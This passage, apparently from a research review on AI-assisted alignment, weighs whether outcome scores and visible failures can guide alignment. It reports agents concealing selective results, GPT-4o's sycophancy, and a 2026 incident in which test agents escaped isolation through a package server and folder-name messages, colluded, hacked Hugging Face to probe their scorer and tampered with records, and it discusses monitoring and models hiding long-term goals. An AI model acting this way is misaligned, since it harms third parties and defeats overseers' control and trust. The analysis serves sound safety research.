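An ablation, which removes one part of a method to see whether that part matters, is one of the simplest ways to check an explanation of why the method works. Wen and colleagues report that their agents, which were given no set workflow, usually ran extensive ablations and removed most of the parts that did nothing. The researchers do not say how often this happened. The agents may have run ablations partly because knowing which parts work helps raise the score. The set-up that worked best let agents run small tests of an idea's assumptions before committing to a full experiment. When the researchers imposed a fixed sequence of steps, agents rushed to full training.

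Evidence on how AI agents handle null findings is mixed. *Beyond fabrication* describes a case study in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all, although their records show that they knew about it. Undoing the selection removed most of the claimed improvement. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites preliminary studies that found a bias towards positive findings in current AI scientists. But *Inference after coding agents* (2026) found that selective analysis depended on the model and the context, and that agents did not choose analyses purely for their statistical significance.

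*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) compares what agents concluded from their experiments with what happened. It covers attempts to speed up the training of a small language model and to improve hardware designs.

| Agent's reading of the result | Truly improved, training speed | Truly improved, hardware design |
|---|---|---|
| An improvement | 16% | 29% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% |
| No verdict stated | 3% | 31% |

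Agents were right 99% of the time when they concluded that a change to the training had not helped, but only 16% of the time when they concluded that it had. Later experiments built on 91% of these supposed improvements. The difference in accuracy is partly because real improvements were rare, so a researcher who always expected failure would usually have been right. In the hardware tasks, results that agents called improvements were no more likely to be real improvements than results on which they gave no verdict. These are capabilities tasks with measured outcomes, so having a score did not stop the agents from misreading their results.

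Recording negative results should be easier for AI systems than for people. Wen and colleagues' agents leave logs of every failed idea, which could save later researchers from repeating them. Someone would still have to judge whether the agents had tested each idea fairly.

### What rewards for outcomes leave untested

In these studies, outcome scores were enough for agents to find useful fixes for failures that people had already learned to measure. The scores also rewarded shortcuts, which people had to find by setting up monitors or inspecting the agents' methods. Wen and colleagues expect that optimising only for outcomes will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, and suggest also training agents to make their work understandable. Similarly, Chen and colleagues required each agent to write a short account of its method before seeing the result, so that it could not invent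 a justification afterwards.

None of this directly tests the worry that training on outcomes would make AI systems worse at the parts of research that alignment most needs. The agents in both alignment studies were already trained when they searched for a higher score. Nobody trained them on that score and then checked whether they had become less likely to report null findings or test their explanations. A direct test would train one copy of a model on outcomes alone and another on both outcomes and the quality of its null findings and explanations, then compare them on problems whose answers the experimenters knew. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) recommends using agents mainly to try to disprove hypotheses, which would be another way to reward this kind of work.

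Planted flaws could supply some of the reward. If every test model has a flaw, an auditor gains nothing by correctly reporting that it found none. But suppose only 20% of the models have flaws, and the auditor must state the probability of a flaw in each one. A standard penalty for such forecasts is

penalty = (stated probability − truth)²,

where the truth is 1 for a flawed model and 0 for a sound one. An auditor that investigates nothing and always says 20% has an average penalty of 0.16. One that finds 60% of flaws, never raises a false alarm and says 0% after every clean audit has a penalty of 0.08. If it instead says 9%, the correct probability after a clean audit, the penalty falls to about 0.073.

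This score would reward both a sensitive search and an honest account of what the search might have missed. It would still be an outcome score, so rewarding outcomes does not require ignoring null findings. But Greenblatt's concern applies here too, because an auditor trained this way would learn how much to trust its searches for flaws that people know how to plant, and could be badly overconfident about its searches for other flaws.

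## Whether failures in use can supply the missing feedback

The flaws that appear when people use a model come from ordinary training, so a developer who studies them does not have to wonder whether a deliberately planted flaw resembles a real one. If models fail often enough, and in ways that developers can see and repair, these failures might give alignment researchers the feedback that laboratory tests do not.

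### The case for iteration

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who has worked at the AI safety organisations Redwood Research and FAR.AI, is unusually confident that this will work. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports that he quit his job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each mistake, as engineers do when a bridge falls. This would be a bad plan if one new model could suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. He thinks that won't happen, because new models need a lot of capital, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been extremely smooth.

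His essay *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues that today's models mostly try to do what people want. He cites an Apollo Research experiment in which a model acting as a stock trader traded on inside information under pressure from its managers. The model almost never did this when its instructions strongly discouraged it, and nearly always did when they encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso concludes that the model had been guessing what its managers wanted. He also cites Cundy and Gleave, who reduced a model's rate of lying from 25% to 5% by training it against a lie detector that read its internal activations.

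He expects each aligned model to help align the next one, and compares this to a proof by induction. People can check the first model, and each new model is weaker than the finished one supervising it for most of its training. One objection is that current models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He replies that they are also too weak to hide such a plan when they reason in writing, and nobody has yet seen one there.

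Others who favour iteration are more cautious about future models. Jan Leike thinks developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models, but he told Transformer that alignment is still on "easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. In *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, his profile for the research training programme MATS, Garriga-Alonso himself limits his claim that alignment is solved to models of the current kind. He says researchers must forecast what future systems will be like and solve their problems before they come up, which is a different task from repairing failures after they happen.

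### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

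According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated evaluations before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off but did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' concerns against the good results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

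The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI tentatively believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics are good. It also planned to give more weight to its expert testers' impressions and to let some users try certain updates early. Simon Willison, who had found the first statement thin, compared the second to a good engineering report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

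This is close to what Garriga-Alonso describes. OpenAI found the failure within days, reversed it, and gained a test it had lacked. But users' ratings probably also helped make the model sycophantic, and users' approval persuaded OpenAI to release it. The flattery became obvious enough for people to object. A milder version might have pleased them for much longer, and it would have looked like an improvement in the same ratings.

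### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were not in public use, and most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The incident is still relevant to iteration because it was a real, unplanned failure that harmed another company.

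In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a given weakness in a program and retrieve a secret string, or flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the internet, but they had access to a server that supplied software packages. They found ways to use it to leave messages for one another and then to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

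Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one, since (0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without hacking the programs. But after reading a paper about the benchmark, they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how they obtained the flags, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

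OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns that contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Training had encouraged some of this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. OpenAI later searched the written reasoning from one of the research model's training runs and found that attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure had become more common as training went on. It believes the unauthorised messaging began with agents generalising from training in which they are supposed to cooperate.

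This account is plausible, but a habit that grew during training did not necessarily cause the break-in. Training a similar model without those rewards, to see whether the behaviour disappears, would be a stronger test. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how to fix it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these are among the questions METR wants outsiders to examine after such incidents, and a full inquiry could take weeks or months. A developer may be training the next model before such an inquiry ends.

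OpenAI found evidence against some other explanations by varying the conditions in a test it built after the incident. The test measured how readily a model attacks infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Adding the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold, so the missing safeguards were an important part of the cause, whatever training had contributed.

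### Warnings that nobody acted on

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

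A week later, the agents' activity knocked out the server. OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared password and blocked the weaknesses the agents had been using. It restarted the tests on 7 July. By 8 July, the agents had found a new way to leave messages, by writing them into folder names, and had regained access to the internet. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the incident had not understood the significance of the message board. They had repaired the server without changing the models that were attacking it.

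OpenAI's later response was much broader. It locked away the research model, paused some training and began isolating risky work more strictly. It now requires monitoring of the written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also expanding training that rewards agents for stopping safely when a task is impossible, and creating exercises that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions.

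Some of these changes address the causes directly and would probably help even if the next incident looked rather different. The evidence for the monitoring is less general. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. The estimate is therefore weaker evidence that the monitors would catch an unfamiliar incident, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

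The break-in also counts against Garriga-Alonso's observation that every new release seemed to reduce reward hacking. The model involved was a research prototype without the usual safeguards, not a release, so the trend might still hold for products, but it did not hold for the models inside the company, which would help to build their successors.

### Why visible failures may be a biased sample

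In both cases, people could see that something had gone wrong. A model that successfully hid its aims would leave no such incident to learn from, so developers could fix every failure they saw and still know nothing about this kind of model.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger accepts much of the case for iteration. He thinks current models are pretty well aligned, and he would expect developers to succeed if they only had to train away faults that are easy to detect. He worries more about training models to pursue goals in the world over long periods, which developers have not yet done much. A model that learns to run a business for profit, for example, learns to gather resources and influence. Enough of this training might produce a model with lasting goals of its own, which would then have a reason to behave well during training to keep those goals from being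 changed. Since it would already be earning high rewards, further training on results would give it no reason to change.

In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance of a catastrophe from this kind of training at 20–25%, higher than for either of the other two routes to misalignment he considered. His estimate is a guess about systems that do not exist yet. But if he is right about how they would behave, a long run of repaired failures would be little evidence about them.

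The difficulty also affects how developers should read a falling number of incidents. For any period,

incidents seen = incidents that happened × share noticed.

A drop in the number of incidents a developer notices doesn't by itself show that its models are misbehaving less. If the developer noticed 100 incidents last year and 10 this year, its models might be misbehaving a tenth as often, or it might be catching a tenth as many of the same number of incidents. To tell which, it also has to estimate the share it notices, for example by staging incidents and seeing how many its monitors catch.

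The agents at Hugging Face provide some evidence about concealment. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its dataset were clearly interested in tampering with their own records, and that about 7% had made a command appear to do something other than what it did. The deception was aimed at the automated scorer, and METR saw none of the agents reason about deceiving people. They discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning, which supports Garriga-Alonso's claim that present models are bad at hiding what they are doing. The tampering also shows that models will try to falsify evidence when they think it will raise their score. METR could not rule out that it had missed more sophisticated tampering.

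### Whether watching methods fail shows how to repair them

Christiano's doubt is different from Hubinger's. In *Returning to ARC*, he says he would not bet on getting useful ideas for a fix from watching current methods fail. He argues that nothing conceptually surprising has to change between a model that hacks Hugging Face to earn a reward and a more capable one that tries to take over the US government. In his view, people have already seen the failure that matters, and they may not learn what to do about it from seeing it again on a larger scale.

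Penalising the behaviour, the obvious response, may only teach a model to avoid being penalised. Christiano thinks evidence from the last few years has made that outcome look more likely. He expects such a model to have a reason to stop people from noticing the problem and regaining control.

Christiano may be too pessimistic about what people can learn from incidents. OpenAI learned that impossible tasks were a major trigger, which suggested giving agents a safe way to stop. In another case, one agent was hesitating over unauthorised code when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission. It would have been hard to guess from first principles that one agent's message would override another's doubts, but developers can train against that. His point applies better to the underlying tendency to seek reward, which OpenAI describes as a long-standing problem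 present in all current frontier models.

An incident can establish that a method failed, and later experiments can sometimes show why, but the incident can't establish that the repair will work on the next model. A period without incidents provides some evidence, but less than it appears to. Under the rule that Littlewood and Strigini used for software, someone with no other information should give a repair that has held for two months an even chance of holding for another two. The rule also assumes that nothing else changes, and developers often replace a model within months.

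### How alike successive models have to be

The two sides mainly disagree about how far experience with one generation of models applies to the next. If each generation fails in much the same ways as the last, and developers can notice and survive those failures, iteration should work. If a later generation can hide its failures or do irreversible harm, the earlier experience might mislead developers.

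Smooth progress in ability does not settle this. In an exchange with Garriga-Alonso, Hubinger agreed that progress had been smooth but said it was exponential, so the gap between each model and its successor keeps growing. Another researcher asked what units he was using. Suppose successive models can complete tasks that take a person 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. The gap grows from 1 hour to 2 to 4, but it is constant on a logarithmic scale because each model handles tasks twice as long as the last. Neither measure shows whether the older model can still supervise the newer one.

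The harm a failure could do might also grow smoothly. Suppose each generation has one serious failure, the first failure has a 0.1% chance of being unrecoverable, and this chance doubles with each generation. If nothing else changes, the results are as follows.

| Generation | Chance that its failure is irrecoverable | Chance of having recovered from every failure so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
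| 5 | 1.6% | 97% |
| 8 | 12.8% | 77% |
| 10 | 51.2% | 28% |

After five generations, developers would probably have a perfect record of recovery and might reasonably think they could keep failing safely, but they would have only a 29% chance of getting through the next five. If the lessons from each failure halved the risk in the next generation, they would cancel the doubling, and the chance of getting through all ten would be 99%. Iteration works in this example if developers learn at least as fast as the stakes rise. The figures are invented, and nobody has measured either rate.

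The Hugging Face incident gives a reason to doubt that experience with one model always applies to another, even a similar one. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on both models took part in the attack, but the research model drove most of it. The research model had also gone through training while agents were using the first message board. This suggests that something that happens in training can make two models of about the same size behave quite differently, although the comparison was not controlled.

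Developers could test continuity more directly by planting flaws in each new model, asking the previous model to find them, and repeating this over several generations. If the older model always found about 80% of the flaws, that would support Garriga-Alonso's plan. If its success fell from 80% to 60% and then to 30% while the models' ordinary scores rose smoothly, that would count against it. Garriga-Alonso has cited an experiment in which people with help from an AI model did better than either did alone. Critics replied that the people and the model were good at different things, so the result may not last once models are better at everything. The test would show whether the critics are right, at least for flaws that people know how to plant.

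Before each release, developers could also write down which failures they expect and how often, and then compare the forecast with what happens. A record of accurate forecasts would be evidence that they understand how one generation leads to the next. OpenAI did not foresee either of the failures described here.

The worry about a biased sample needs another test, because planted flaws and forecasts don't cover failures that nobody has imagined. Researchers could re-examine old models with newer tools and count the serious misbehaviour missed at the time. OpenAI did something like this after the break-in. Its search of past training found that cheating had become more common, and that unauthorised messaging had become more serious although its rate had hardly changed. For that model, the visible incidents had understated the problem. If similar searches found nothing serious in several older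 generations, even as the tools improved, developers would have better reason to trust that the failures they see are representative.
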